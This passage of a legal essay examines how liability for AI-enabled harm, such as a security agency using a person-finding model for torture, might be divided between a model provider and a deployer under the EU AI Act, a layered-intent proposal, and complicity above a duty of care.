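A legislature can write down a provider's duties in advance instead of leaving judges to decide afterwards what the provider should have done. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. As explained earlier, D could take over as the provider of such a system, and P would then have to help D comply. The Act's Article 25, which *Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces as amended in 2026, also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs.

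A duty of this kind would apply in the location and adaptation variants whether or not anyone at P had heard of any torture. P would also be less likely to be ignorant, because its staff would learn from a written agreement that D was building a program to rank people for a public authority. D would have to assess the program's risks to people's fundamental rights.

But the duties on P are mostly duties to help D comply. P could document its product well, perform all its other duties, and still supply torturers. P can also use the opt-out for providers that forbid high-risk use, even if it never checks whether customers obey the ban. The Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover the agency's program. Where the Act does apply, breaking it leads to fines rather than compensation for victims.

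Some of the burden falls on lawful users, since a police force that wants to find lost hikers may need the same paperwork as one that wants to find dissidents. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance team that costs €200,000 a year takes 0.02% of revenue at a company earning €1 billion, but 10% at one earning €2 million. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its model's weights probably could not sign a useful agreement with people it has never met.

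The 2026 amendment addresses some of these complaints. It came into force on 27 July and eases the requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also postpones the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stand-alone rules had been due in August 2026, so people harmed by those systems will wait 16 months longer for this protection.

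### Responsibility by layers of intent

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to the choices people make at each stage. Someone decides what a model should optimise, someone trains it, someone chooses its users and safeguards, and users write the requests. Those who use or operate the model must respond if it does harm. Each party's responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose manufacturer chooses its shape but not how any particular throw lands.

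P would have some responsibility in the location variant, because it designed and trained the model. It would have more in the adaptation variant, where its engineers deliberately made the model better at finding people, and still more if it ignored reports of torture. D and the agency would be responsible for their own choices. The proposal's main attraction is that P's responsibility increases by degrees, whereas under complicity P is innocent until it knows enough and then an accomplice.

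The proposal uses "intention" too broadly. An engineer who trains a model to predict text intends it to predict text, and may never have thought about prisoners. Hilbert accepts this, but says it is enough that deliberate choices made a category of harm foreseeable. The test then depends mostly on foreseeability, which makes it much closer to negligence than to Milanovic's indirect intent. Many of the examples also involve systems whose own behavior is harmful, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, whereas torture depends on an interrogator's free choice. The proposal does, however, allow a user's deliberate misuse to shift responsibility away from the developer.

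Hilbert gives no formula for turning intentions into percentages, and accepts joint and several liability where the harm is indivisible. P could therefore owe the full €10 million even after a careful assessment of everyone's share. The paper also considers pooled funds, such as the American fund that uses a tax on every vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines. A similar fund for AI could pay the €7 million that D can't. The cost would fall on all providers and, through higher prices, on lawful users, including the customers of small companies that never sold anything to a security agency.

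Hilbert also suggests that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the provider should have to prove that it took adequate care. This would help victims who can't inspect the model. A large provider with good records could often meet this burden, but a small one that was just as careful might lack the records to prove it.

### Complicity above a duty of care

P is not responsible under any of these standards in the office-work variant, and it would be odd if it were. The standards differ from complicity mainly in how they can apply to the location and adaptation variants. Unlike complicity, they don't distinguish between a company that was careless and one that knew.

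A legislature could keep that distinction by placing complicity above a general duty of care. Under the law on genocide, which has a similar structure, Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide without being an accomplice. The two levels could also carry different liability for AI providers. A careless provider would pay only its own share, €3 million in the example. A provider that knowingly helped would be liable for the whole €10 million and would have to recover what it could from D. Some American states already draw a similar line, limiting careless defendants to their share while making people who cause harm intentionally liable for all of it.

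This seems to me the fairest way to divide the risk that D can't pay, except that victims of a merely careless provider would still lose €7 million. Compulsory insurance for deployers in dangerous fields would reduce that loss, though insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing and the premiums would burden small deployers most. Courts should also keep the easier negligence claim from replacing the harder claim of knowing assistance. If victims always sued only for negligence, a company that had knowingly helped torturers could describe its conduct as an oversight.

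The gap between €3 million and €10 million would give P more reason not to learn about torture, so the duty of care has to include reading credible reports and acting on them. If letters about the agency went unopened because nobody at P had the job of reading them, P would owe its share for carelessness, but it would owe the whole amount if a manager had been wilfully blind to them.
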